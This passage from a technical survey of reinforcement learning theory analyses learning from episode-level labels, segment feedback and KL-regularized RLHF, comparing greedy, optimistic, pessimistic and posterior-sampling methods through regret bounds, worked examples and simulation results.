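The joint objective avoids the trap. Suppose λ = 1 and the fixed policy also folds in thirds. After n such episodes, the objective is 0.59 − 0.04n for C with either reward model, 0.39 for D with the false model, and 0.40 for A with the true one. After five episodes, A has the highest objective, so the robot tries halves. It receives a label of 0.40, which rules out the false model.

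The pipeline fails because it treats the fitted model's rewards as if the learner had observed them. Least squares isn't the cause, since both models fit the labels perfectly. Optimism about values doesn't help, because the learner builds its confidence set around the wrong rewards and soon excludes the correct value function. Efroni and colleagues also fit a reward model first, but they use a bonus or random noise to account for the model's uncertainty, so the learner still has reason to try an untried fold.

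The trap also requires every tie between the reward models to go to the false one, which Chen, Jia and colleagues assume. If the learner broke ties at random, it would eventually pick the true model. After 26 episodes this would leave only A, and the robot would fold in halves. The proof shows that the pipeline has no general guarantee, but not how often it fails in practice.

When someone else has already collected the data, fitting the rewards first can be safe. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a learner with n recorded trajectories, each with its total score. They fit the reward model by least squares and prove that its estimate of any policy's value is wrong by at most about

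H^{3/2} √(C ln(R/δ) / n)

where R is the number of candidate reward models and C is the largest ratio between how often the policy and the data visit the same pair at the same step. If half of the recorded episodes ended in halves and half in thirds, C would be at most 2 and the learner would soon identify the true model. If none ended in halves, C would be infinite for the policy that folds in halves. So fitting first works when the data cover every policy the learner might choose, but in the trap the fitted model itself prevents the learner from collecting such data.

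Jia and colleagues prove that the data need to cover only individual steps, not whole trajectories, even though each label describes a whole trajectory. Suppose that a robot chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps, its choices don't affect the state, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always makes the same choices is about a million times as likely to produce its trajectory as random choices are, but only twice as likely to take each individual action. The ratio for individual steps is the one that matters because, given the current state, the earlier and later parts of a recorded episode vary independently, so errors in one part can't keep cancelling errors in the other.

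### An exponential gap between one label and a reward at every step

The sample bound of Chen, Jia and colleagues grows with C_cov no matter how simple the rewards are. When the learner sees a reward at every step, simple rewards can offset a very large C_cov. Another two-step construction in the same paper shows that this advantage can disappear when the learner sees only one label per episode.

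The learner chooses a direction a from a list of N directions in d-dimensional space. One of them, v, is the best, but the learner does not know which. The next state records the choice, and the second action has no effect. The expected rewards are

first step: ⅓ (1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − b))

second step: ⅓ (1 − a·v)

The directions are far enough apart that a·v exceeds the threshold b only when a = v.

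If the learner sees both rewards, the second one makes the problem easy. It is linear in v, so every choice reveals something about where v points, and about d²/ε² episodes are enough. If the learner sees only the total, the two a·v terms cancel:

total: ⅔ + ⅓ max(0, a·v − b)

With b = ⅔, the label is a success with probability 0.67 for every wrong direction and 0.78 for the right one. A wrong choice shows only that v is some other direction, so the learner has to try the listed directions one by one. The list can contain 1.5^(d/2) directions, which is about 640 million for d = 100 and 4 × 10¹⁷ for d = 200. With per-step rewards and ε = 0.1, the number of episodes needed rises only from about 1 million to 4 million over the same range of d, ignoring constants and logarithms.

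This is consistent with the positive result because C_cov is also exponential here. Each of the N directions leads to its own next state, and no distribution μ can give all of them probability greater than 1/N, so C_cov is N. The problem is easy with per-step rewards because a different measure, the eluder dimension, is small for the reward at each step, though it is exponential in d for the total reward.

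If the rewards were exactly linear, their total would be linear too, and the learner would lose little by seeing only the sum. The gap comes from the kink at b. A designer who relies on a simple reward model therefore has to check that the sum over steps is simple too.

The learner in this construction sees its own trajectory. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* proves that when a learner sees only the total score, the regret must also contain a factor exponential in H.

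### Thumbs-up labels for long episodes

For binary labels, the length of the episode can make learning exponentially harder even when the reward is simple. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du and colleagues prove this for a learner that receives one verdict on each of m equal segments. For any small constant c, on some problems every learner has a regret, in points of hidden score, of at least order

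e^((½ − c) H r_max / m) √(SAmN)

once N is large enough. Here r_max is the largest size of the mean reward at a step. Liu and colleagues later removed c and proved a lower bound of order e^(H r_max / 2m) d√(mN) for rewards with d features. The exponential factor is the same as in the regret bound for the SegBiTS algorithm, so no better algorithm could remove it.

Suppose H = 20 and r_max = 0.5, so that a whole episode scores at most 10. With one label per episode, the exponential factor in the lower bound of Liu and colleagues is e⁵, or about 148. With five segments, each segment scores at most 2 and the factor is e, or about 2.7. The bound also includes a factor of √m, where m is the number of segments, so it falls from about 148d√N to 6.1d√N.

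The reason is that the logistic curve is almost flat at high scores. Compare a policy that scores 10 with one that scores 9:

| | One verdict per episode | Five verdicts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Score behind each verdict | 10 or 9 | 2 or 1.8 |
| Chance of a thumbs down, better policy | 0.0045% | 11.9% |
| Chance of a thumbs down, worse policy | 0.0123% | 14.2% |
| Episodes needed to separate them by two standard errors | about 55,000 | about 180 |

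Both policies almost always get a thumbs up for the whole episode, so the learner has to wait for very rare failures. When the judge sees the same behaviour in five pieces, each piece is closer to the steep part of the curve.

The proofs use problems in which every policy is at the flat end. A stricter judge, who approved about half of the episodes, would give much more informative labels. The lower bound also applies only to regret in hidden score. Always choosing the worse policy in the table loses a full point of hidden score per episode, but only about 8 thumbs up in 100,000 episodes, so the exponential factor may not apply to a learner evaluated on thumbs up.

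The lower bound also covers only long runs. With SA = 100 and c = 0.1, Du and colleagues' bound for one verdict per episode applies only after about 8.8 million episodes, and its exponential factor is then 55 instead of 148.

Du and colleagues simulated SegBiTS on a problem with 9 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and r_max = 0.5. Over 20 runs of 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased. This is weak evidence that having fewer segments unavoidably raises regret, because the algorithm's settings include the curvature constant. With one label per episode, this constant is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹. With any ordinary penalty on large rewards, 30,000 labels then barely reduce the noise that SegBiTS adds to its estimates.

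### Why extra segments barely help with summed scores

With summed scores, the number of segments appears only in the logarithmic factors of the regret bound. If each of 20 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the episode's total has a standard deviation of 4.5. Five segment scores have a standard deviation of 2 each, but their sum, which estimates the episode's total, also has a standard deviation of 4.5. The learner gets five times as many labels, but each covers a fifth as many steps, and Du and colleagues explain that these two effects cancel.

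Their lower bound does not depend on the number of segments either. For linear features, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that are both of order d√(HN), up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 3 states and 5 actions, Du and colleagues found that regret stayed almost the same for small numbers of segments and fell slightly for large ones.

A team that can afford more labels should therefore divide its episodes if the judges give a thumbs up or down. With calibrated numerical scores, dividing them should make little difference over a long run. Liu and colleagues also found no substantial benefit in letting the learner choose where to cut after seeing the trajectory, and equal segments minimise their regret bound. For a 20-step episode with r_max = 0.5, the worst-case curvature constants of two segments add up to 301 if each has 10 steps, but to 1,824 if one has 5 and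 the other 15.

### When optimism explores too much

Optimism saved the robot from the trap because folding in halves once could rule out the false model. In a richer class of reward models, each trial may rule out almost nothing. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) proves that in such a class an optimistic learner can need exponentially many trials, even if the true reward is linear.

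In their example, the learner repeatedly chooses a direction in d-dimensional space and sees its exact reward. The reward is linear, but the learner's models are two-layer neural networks, which can also represent a linear reward with a narrow bump added in some direction. As long as the data allow a bump in an untried direction, the optimistic learner has a reason to try it. It finds no bump and moves to the next direction where one is still possible.

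A bump in the reward could be in far too many places for a learner to check them all. If d = 20 and the bump covers only the directions whose inner product with its centre exceeds 0.9, each trial rules out less than a ten-millionth of the possible positions. A learner that assumed the reward was linear could work it out from 20 trials.

This assumption would be harmful if there really were a bump, but then no algorithm could find the best direction quickly. Dong and colleagues prove that, when the reward is a single neural unit that is zero almost everywhere, any algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) trials in the worst case. For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁸ trials. An optimistic learner therefore loses the quick solution to the easy problem and still can't solve the hard one in a practical number of trials.

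Dong and colleagues propose the more modest goal of finding a *local maximum*, a choice that no small change would improve. Their algorithm, ViOlin, alternates between updating its model and choosing what the model predicts to be best, without adding a bonus for uncertainty. It trains the model to predict both the reward and how the reward changes around the current choice. If these predictions are accurate, following the model leads to a local maximum, which is also the best choice overall when the reward has only one peak. For two-layer networks, regret against a local maximum grows as N^{3/4}.

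This result does not carry over directly to noisy human labels, because ViOlin estimates slopes from small differences between exact rewards, which noise would swamp. Dong and colleagues also prove that, with noise, every algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to d in some problems just to find an approximate local maximum. The example still shows that the case for optimism depends on the reward model. It is strong for a linear model with a few features, and much weaker for a neural network that can fit the data while predicting high rewards almost anywhere else.

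### When existing data make exploration unnecessary

A learner may not need to explore if it already has labelled episodes that cover good behaviour. Jia and colleagues' guarantee for separately fitted rewards requires data that cover every policy the learner might choose. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a guarantee that requires coverage of only the best policy.

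Their algorithm, OPAC, resembles the joint method of Chen, Jia and colleagues but replaces optimism with *pessimism*. It alternates between two steps:

1. Choose the value function and the reward model together, so that they fit the data but make the current policy look as poor as possible compared with the recorded behaviour.
2. Shift the policy towards actions that have a high value even under this pessimistic estimate.

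Optimism is useful when the learner can test a favourable guess. With fixed data it can't, so it may choose a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it. Pessimism discourages the learner from choosing such policies.

With rewards between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, OPAC needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories to find a policy within ε of the best. C is the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state-action pair at a given step to how often the recorded policy does. If C = 2 and ε is 10% of the maximum total reward, this is about 5,000 trajectories for 5 steps and 80,000 for 20 steps, before constants and logarithms.

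No algorithm can improve on the factor H⁴/ε². Ren and Xie prove this with a deterministic problem with one state per step and two actions, so the difficulty can't come from learning the transitions. When the learner sees a reward at every step, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing all the rewards into one label.

This seems to conflict with the online results, in which one summed score is asymptotically as good as separate rewards. The difference probably comes from the assumptions about noise. Du and colleagues assume that each step adds independent noise, so the errors partly cancel. Ren and Xie only require the label to be between 0 and H and correct on average. For 20 steps, a judge could then answer either 0 or 20, with a standard deviation of up to 10, whereas the sum of 20 independent rewards between 0 and 1 has a standard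 deviation of at most about 2.2. A person who gives one overall impression may be closer to the judge who answers 0 or 20.

OPAC also works with comparisons between recorded trajectories, and the main term of its bound has the same dependence on H and C. The bound also has constants that depend on the preference curve, and these may be large when totals differ by many points and the curve is flat.

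The main practical difficulty is that C depends on the best policy, which the user does not know. A thousand recordings of a robot folding shirts in thirds can't show whether folding in halves would be better, and the user couldn't tell from the labels that a better fold was missing. Someone would still have to try folding in halves to find out.

A distribution that covers the best policy helps only if the learner has data from it. Xie and colleagues prove that the existence of such a distribution is not enough for efficient online exploration. One always exists, since the best policy produces one itself, so its existence doesn't indicate how hard the problem is. Coverability is a stronger condition because it requires one distribution to cover all policies.

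Learning from existing data can also fail when the label is not a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose an episode succeeds only if every step does, as when one bad fold ruins the shirt. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and C = 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies that guaranteeing an expected shortfall below one eighth takes at least 262,000 trajectories. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) contains a similar lower bound for algorithms that sample complete outputs from a reference policy and see only a final reward.

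The number is so large because the data may contain almost no successes. If the recorded robot chose at random between a right and a wrong action at each of 20 steps, about one episode in a million would succeed, and a failure does not reveal which step went wrong. If it took the right action with probability 0.95 at each step, 36% of its episodes would succeed. This may be one reason the laundry-folding robots described at the start began from human demonstrations.

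Ren and Xie identify cases between sums and all-or-nothing outcomes in which learning from existing data remains efficient. One coefficient measures how well the final outcome preserves differences between the rewards of individual steps, and another measures how well these differences are preserved when the learner works backwards through the episode. If both coefficients are moderate and the outcome can be built up one step at a time, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially with H.

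## Proofs that greedy choice can suffice near a reference policy

People who train language models on human feedback usually maximise reward while penalising the model for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model it started from. They do this partly because training without the penalty can damage abilities the model already has. With the penalty, the best policy is random, so even a greedy learner keeps trying alternatives. Theorists have proved that the greedy learner's regret can then grow as slowly as ln N, where N is the number of rounds.

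In most of this work, the starting state is a prompt x, and a whole response a counts as a single action. The learner receives one label for the response, or one comparison between two responses.

### The penalised objective

The learner tries to maximise

J(π) = E[R(a)] − (1/η) KL(π, π_ref)

Here R(a) is the hidden reward of response a to a given prompt, and π_ref is the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, π_ref), is the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over responses drawn from π. It is 0 if π and π_ref are the same, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if π always gives a response that π_ref gives half the time. A larger η makes the penalty weaker.

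A short calculation gives the best policy. Since R(a) = (1/η) ln e^(ηR(a)), the reward and the penalty combine into one logarithm:

J(π) = (1/η) E[ln(π_ref(a) e^(ηR(a)) / π(a))]

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(a) e^(ηR(a)) over all responses, and define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(ηR(a)) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = (1/η) ln Z − (1/η) KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly (1/η) KL(π, π*).

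Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0.4 and 0.9. The best policy depends on η as follows:

| η | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.943 |

If all rewards are between 0 and 1, then e^(ηR(a)) and Z are both between 1 and e^η. The best policy therefore gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference policy. The same bounds hold for the greedy policy, which has the same form with the estimated reward R̂ in place of R, as long as the estimates stay between 0 and 1. When η = 1, a response with a reference probability of 1% keeps a probability of at least 0.37%, whatever its estimated reward. When η = 10, the minimum is about 1 in 2.2 million.

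### Why regret can be logarithmic

Without a penalty, a small error in the estimated rewards either makes no difference or changes the learner's choice and loses the full gap in reward between the two options. A penalty makes the policy shift gradually as the error grows. Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy takes each of its two routes half the time, and η = 1. If the robot overestimates route B's success rate by 0.1, it loses 0.0012 per round on the penalised objective. Halving the error to 0.05 divides the loss by four, to 0.0003.

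After t rounds, a typical error is proportional to 1/√t. Losses proportional to the error add up to about 2√N over N rounds, or 200 for N = 10,000. Losses proportional to the squared error add up to about ln N, or roughly 10.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to obtain logarithmic regret in this setting without assuming that the data cover all the relevant responses. Their learner receives a noisy score for each response and is optimistic. In each round it fits a reward model by least squares, adds a bonus b(a) for uncertainty, and samples from the policy proportional to π_ref(a) e^(η(R̂(a) + b(a))). Its regret is at most of order

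η d ln(C_R N/δ)

where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, C_R is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

Earlier analyses dropped the penalty terms partway through the proof and so got the usual √N bound. Zhao and colleagues keep these terms and bound the regret of a round by η times an average squared error. This average is first taken over responses from a policy π′ that is optimal for some reward between the true and estimated rewards. The learner has never followed π′, so it has no data from it. Optimism solves this problem because, if the optimistic reward is at least the true reward for every response, the bound is largest when π′ is the learner's own policy. The regret of the round is then at most 4η times the average squared bonus under the policy the learner follows.

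In the simplest case, with K options and no prompts, this kind of optimism is close to the best possible. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that an optimistic learner's regret over N rounds is at most of order ηK(ln N)², and that every learner has a lower bound of order ηK ln(N/(η²K)). Both bounds hold while η is below √(N/K). Above that threshold, the penalty is too weak to help, and the best possible regret returns to about √(KN). With 10 options and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is η = 100.

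### The greedy algorithm and its proof

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a learner can drop the bonus and still have logarithmic regret. Their learner receives comparisons. Each round works as follows:

1. A prompt arrives. The learner draws one response from its current policy and a second from the reference policy.
2. A person picks the better response.
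3. The learner fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Its next policy is the best one for this model, proportional to π_ref(a) e^(ηR̂(a)).

The learner never has to compute a confidence set or a bonus, either of which can be very hard to compute for a complicated reward model. It still has to sample from the policy in step 4. One exact method is to draw responses from the reference policy and accept each with probability e^(η(R̂(a) − 1)), but this can take e^η draws on average.

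The proof for the Bradley–Terry model starts from the same squared-error bound. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the greedy policy unchanged, so only errors in the difference between two responses' rewards matter. The regret of a round is at most η times the average squared error in this difference, where the first response is drawn from the in-between policy π′ and the second from the reference policy.

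Without optimism, π′ may differ from the learner's policy. But both are within a factor of e^η of the reference policy, so π′ gives each response at most e^(2η) times the probability that the learner's policy does. The proof can therefore replace π′ with the learner's policy and multiply the bound by e^(2η). The remaining error is on pairs with one response from the learner and one from the reference policy, which are the pairs that people label. Maximum likelihood keeps this error small, and the eluder dimension limits its total over all rounds.

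The resulting regret is at most

4η e^(2η+1) d ln(C_R N/δ)

This has the same order in N as the optimistic bound. The main theorem of Wu and colleagues includes only a factor of e^η, which is 2.7 at η = 1 and 22,000 at η = 10. Their appendix proves the larger bound above, whose factor of 4η e^(2η+1) is 80 at η = 1 and 53 billion at η = 10.

A companion theorem for recorded data makes the role of the reference policy clearer. If both responses in every recorded pair come from the reference policy, about

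6η e^(2η+1) ln(C_R/δ) / ε

comparisons are enough to find a policy within ε of the best on the penalised objective. The learner doesn't have to choose any of these responses itself. When the penalty is strong, the reference policy already explores enough.

### Why this is consistent with the two-route failure

The greedy delivery robot at the start could get stuck on the worse route, A, after one unlucky trial of the better route, B. Suppose a penalised robot has the same bad luck and estimates A's success rate at 1 and B's at 0. If the reference policy takes each route half the time, the penalised robot's greedy policy still takes B with probability 1/(1 + e^η). At η = 1 this is 27%, so the robot soon corrects its mistake. At η = 10 it is about 1 in 22,000, although it rises to 1 in 400 once the estimate for A has fallen to 0.6.

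The original robot has no penalty, which corresponds to an infinite η. Its probability of trying B again is 0, and the factor e^(2η) in the regret bound is infinite, so the theorem puts no limit on its regret.

The comparison protocol also protects the robot, because the second trip in each round follows the reference policy. That policy tries B half the time, even if the robot's own policy never does.

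### Greedy choice without a reference response

This protection raises the question of whether greedy choice works only because someone else explores. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, show that the second response isn't essential when the learner receives a score. Their learner draws one response per round from its own greedy policy and fits the reward by least squares. Its regret is at most of order

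η e^(2η) ln N ln(C_R N/δ)

The theorem allows any random score between 0 and 1, so it also covers a thumbs up or down if the reward is the probability of a thumbs up.

Because the ratio is bounded, every past policy gave each response at least e^(−2η) times its probability under the in-between policy π′, so every past round provides some information about the error under π′. Least squares keeps the total squared error under the past policies to about ln(C_R N/δ). Averaging over the t − 1 past rounds bounds the squared error under π′ by about e^(2η) ln(C_R N/δ)/(t − 1), and summing over rounds gives the factor ln N.

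This bound doesn't include the eluder dimension, which can be exponentially large for rich reward models such as neural networks. The same paper proves a bound of the same order for the comparison algorithm of Wu and colleagues.

The next table shows the factors that multiply ln(C_R N/δ) for N = 10,000, ignoring constants.

| Method | Factor | η = 1, d = 10 | η = 1, d = 1,000 | η = 10, d = 1,000 |
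|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, Zhao and colleagues | ηd | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Greedy, original proof | η e^(2η) d | 74 | 7,400 | 4.9 trillion |
| Greedy, Wang, Hong and Wang | η e^(2η) ln N | 68 | 68 | 45 billion |

Greedy choice has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong and the reward class is complicated, while optimism has the better one when the penalty is weak. Wang, Hong and Wang show that the bound for optimism also levels off at order √(dN) however large η becomes. These are upper bounds on regret, so the method with the smaller bound doesn't necessarily have lower regret.

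Greedy choice also works when people's preferences don't fit any list of scores. The goal is then a penalised version of the von Neumann winner. Wu and colleagues proved logarithmic regret for this case, but with a factor that contains η³e^(9η), or about 8,100 at η = 1. Wang, Hong and Wang reduced that term to ηe^η, or about 2.7 at η = 1. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) also obtains regret polynomial in ln N for greedy choice under a more structured preference model, assuming the responses' features vary enough.

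### What the regret leaves out

A policy can have low regret on the penalised objective and still lose a lot of reward. When η = 1, the best penalised policy for the delivery robot takes the worse route 45% of the time. It has no penalised regret, but loses 90 deliveries in every thousand compared with always taking the better route. Ji and colleagues note more generally that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have the best ordinary regret. The theorem is relevant if the user wants the model to stay near the reference policy for its own sake. If the penalty is only a way to keep training stable, the lost reward still matters.

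In the comparison protocol, Wu and colleagues also leave the second response out of the regret, counting only the learned policy's shortfall. The regret in the section on comparisons averages over both episodes. By that measure, their regret would grow linearly, because the reference policy never improves. For the delivery robot at η = 10, each reference trip falls 0.043 short of the best penalised value, or 0.022 per round after averaging. This omission may not matter if paid annotators see the responses, but it does if the second response goes to a real user. The single-response algorithm of Wang, Hong and Wang has no such uncounted shortfall.

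A strong penalty also leaves little to gain from learning. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's value is within η/8 of the best, by Hoeffding's lemma. At η = 1, a learner that ignored every label and kept the reference policy would lose at most 0.125 per round. With an eluder dimension of 10, 1,000 candidate reward models and a 5% probability of failure, the regret bound for the comparison algorithm falls below 0.125N only after about 140,000 rounds. At η = 10 there is more to gain, but the bound stays above the reference policy's largest possible regret for more than 20 trillion rounds.

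The value of η is also meaningful only relative to the range of the rewards. If the hidden scores ran from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the policy ratio e^(2η) would become e^(10η), which is about 22,000 even at η = 1.

### When a good response is rare

Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy choice needs an exponential factor. A separate calculation on a small example, not from their paper, suggests that it needs some factor of this kind.

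Suppose η = 10 and there are two responses, an ordinary one with a reward of 0 and a rare one with a reward of 1. The reference policy gives the rare response with probability e^(−10), or about once in 22,000 attempts. Its higher reward offsets this low probability, so the best penalised policy gives it about half the time.

Before the learner has tried the rare response, rewards of 0 and 1 for it fit the data equally well. If the fitted model uses 0, the greedy policy is the reference policy. A learner that draws one response per round then takes 22,000 rounds on average to find the rare one, losing 0.069 per round on the penalised objective, or about 1,500 in total. For a general η, the same construction gives a total loss of about 0.69 e^η/η, so no proof could remove the exponential factor for every version of the greedy rule. Drawing a second response from the reference policy each round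 only halves the average number of rounds needed.

An optimistic learner finds the rare response much sooner. Each time it gives the ordinary response, that response's bonus shrinks, while the untried response keeps an optimistic reward of 1. With the bonus of Ji and colleagues, 100,000 planned rounds and δ = 0.05, the learner's chance of giving the rare response rises to about 8% after it has tried the ordinary one 500 times.

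The case for optimism is strongest when people hope to find responses much better than the reference model's usual ones. When good responses are already fairly common under the reference policy, an optimism bonus adds little to the exploration the policy already provides. If the reference policy gives a response probability 0, the penalty for using it is infinite, so neither optimistic exploration nor reward maximisation will ever try it.

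### Other penalties

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one of a family of penalties. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study penalties of the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = E[f(π(a)/π_ref(a))]

where the average is over responses from the reference policy and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(x) = x ln x gives the usual penalty. One motivation for using others is that a learner can exploit errors in its reward model in regions with little data, and some penalties may discourage this more strongly.

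If h is the inverse of the derivative f′, the best policy is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) h(η(R(a) − λ))

where the number λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The analysis requires the reference policy to give every response a positive probability. It also requires f′ to be invertible and undefined at 0. The penalty for dropping a response then becomes infinitely steep as its probability approaches 0, so the best policy never drops one completely. This excludes the total variation distance and the plain chi-squared penalty. A mixture of the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler penalties is allowed.

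One of the two rules the paper analyses for choosing responses is optimistic. It draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy, then adds a bonus to the fitted rewards. Its regret is logarithmic, with an extra constant that depends on f. This constant is 1 for the usual penalty, less than 1 for the chi-squared mixture, and at least 1 for the forward Kullback–Leibler penalty, which swaps the roles of the two policies. The learner must compute its uncertainty in every round, which is easy for linear rewards but generally requires solving a difficult optimisation problem.

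The alternative uses the slope of h in place of a bonus. Where h is steep, a small error in the reward causes a large error in the policy, so the learner draws more of its responses there. Its exploration policy is proportional to

π_ref(a) h′(η(R̂(a) − λ))

For the usual penalty, h is an exponential and equals its own derivative, so this is the greedy policy. In some rounds, the learner draws both responses from the exploration policy. In the others, it tilts one response towards high estimated rewards and the other towards low ones, in case the estimates are badly wrong. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mixing formula gives tilted rounds a probability of 50% to 56%.

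This method needs no measure of uncertainty, but it needs a reward model that varies smoothly with its parameters, a reweighted likelihood and a way to sample from the tilted policies. Its guarantee is also weaker, because Wu, Shi and colleagues prove only in the limit of many rounds that the final policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They give no regret bound for the responses sampled during learning, many of which the learner chooses for their low estimated reward.

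### Episodes with many steps

A language model can treat a whole response as one action because it chooses every word, whereas a robot's trajectory also depends on things the robot doesn't control, such as how cloth slips.

Zhao and colleagues extend their optimistic method to many-step problems, with a penalty at every step. The best policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) e^(ηQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward still to come, minus future penalties. The regret is again logarithmic, with an extra factor of H². But the theorem assumes the learner sees a reward at every step, so it doesn't cover episodes with a single label. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) also uses bonuses for many-step problems, and bounds an episode's regret by a sum of squared bonuses over its steps.

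Wu and colleagues leave greedy choice over many steps to future work. The bounded ratio is much less useful there, because if each action's probability can change by a factor of e^η, the probability of a whole trajectory can change by a factor of e^(ηH) over H steps. The exponent is larger still when future reward can exceed 1.

Such factors can be very large when learning from recorded data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies Q-learning, which updates the estimated value of an action from its reward and the estimated value of the next state. Without a bonus, the guarantee contains a factor of e^(ηH(H+1)), which is about 10¹³ for H = 5 steps and η = 1. A pessimistic version, which subtracts a bonus for uncertainty, removes this factor.

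## Simulations comparing greedy, optimistic and sampled choice

In a simulation, researchers choose the reward function, hide it from the learner and use it to generate the labels. They can then measure regret exactly, which is impossible with real human labels. The next table lists simulations from papers already discussed and from *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), an early paper with a regret guarantee for learning from comparisons.

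| Simulation | Task | Labels | Rules | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 10 × 15 grid, 30 steps | one noiseless verdict per episode | policy gradient | 40 |
| Du and colleagues, verdicts | 9 states, 5 actions, 100 steps, 30,000 episodes | 1 to 100 verdicts per episode | sampling | 20 |
| Du and colleagues, scores | 3 states, 5 actions, 100 steps, 1,000 episodes | 1 to 100 summed scores per episode | optimism | 20 |
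| Wu and colleagues | 6 responses, 1 step | one comparison per round | greedy and optimistic | 5 |
| Novoseller and colleagues | 6 states, 2 actions, 50 steps, and two other tasks | one comparison per round | sampling and random exploration | 100 |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | cart and pole, 150 steps, 30 rounds | at most 150 comparisons in total | three versions of sampling | 10 |

Of these simulations, only Wu and colleagues' runs greedy and optimistic learners on the same problem. None compares optimism with sampling on the same labels, so they don't show whether the weaker regret bounds for sampling matter in practice.

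### Greedy choice against a bonus

In Wu and colleagues' main test, each prompt x and each of the six responses a is a list of five random numbers between 0 and 1. The hidden reward is xᵀWa, where W is a 5 × 5 matrix of unknown weights. In each comparison, one response comes from the learner's policy and the other from the reference policy. Two optimistic learners add 0.3 and 0.5 times the uncertainty, respectively, to their fitted rewards, while the greedy learner adds nothing. All three use η = 1.

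Regret grew at nearly the same rate under all three rules, though greedy choice did slightly worse as rounds accumulated. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger constant in the greedy bound. They plot the results but give no final figures. With only five runs, a difference this slight could be due to chance.

This problem favours greedy choice because the learner can't avoid exploring. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference policy is uniform, the greedy policy gives every response a probability of at least 1/(1 + 5e), or 6.9%, whatever the labels. The second response adds more exploration because it is drawn from the reference policy, which samples each response about 17 times in 100 rounds. The changing prompts also help, because comparing the same two responses tests a different combination of weights each time.

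A better rule also can't reduce regret by much, because at η = 1 even the reference policy loses at most 0.125 per round.

The rewards may be larger than 1. With every entry drawn between 0 and 1, xᵀWa averages about 3.1 unless the code rescales it. Rewards of that size would let the policy move further from the reference policy than η = 1 suggests, but the worst of the six responses would still typically have a probability of about 4%.

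Wu and colleagues also ran the greedy learner at η = 2 and η = 3, and it converged each time. They did not run an optimistic learner at these values. With rewards between 0 and 1, the minimum probability is about 1% at η = 3. It falls to 1 in 110,000 at η = 10, which they did not test.

A second test uses preferences that need not fit any score. Finding the most uncertain response took too much computation here, so the "optimistic" learner draws one or three candidates from its greedy policy and uses the best as its second response. With one candidate, this is just another greedy draw, and with three, it favours responses that already look good rather than uncertain ones. The curves were again similar, but this is weak evidence about the effect of optimism.

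### Tasks with and without a trap

Exploration should matter most when a small reward is easy to find and a large one is far away. Novoseller and colleagues include such a task, RiverSwim, which has six states in a row. One action soon earns a small reward, but the learner reaches the large one only by persisting with the other action.

Dueling Posterior Sampling draws two sets of rewards and transition probabilities from its posterior, runs the best policy for each, and receives a comparison. The experiments tested it against EPMC, which explores by acting at random with some probability, and against a sampling method that sees the true reward at every step. The labels were generated at five noise levels. In RiverSwim, in random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, and in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat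 EPMC and came close to the method that sees the rewards. These results are also reported as curves.

Novoseller and colleagues did not test a greedy learner, but their tuning results hint at how one might have done. In one version of their method, a setting α multiplies the variance of the sampled rewards, so α = 0 would make the learner greedy about rewards. They tried values from 0.01 to 1. The learner did best with the most exploration (α = 1) in RiverSwim, which has a trap, and with the least (α = 0.01) in the random problems, which have none. This evidence is weak because another setting changed at the same time and performance was fairly stable across many settings.

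Unexpectedly, most versions of the method did better in RiverSwim with moderately noisy labels than with almost noiseless ones. Almost noiseless labels made it harder for the learner to leave the small reward, probably because they show which episode earned more but not how much more. Suppose one episode earns 0.2 more than another. It wins 55% of comparisons with moderate noise, but practically all of them with almost no noise, just as it would if it had earned 20 more. With almost no noise, the learner therefore has less evidence that the nearby reward is small.

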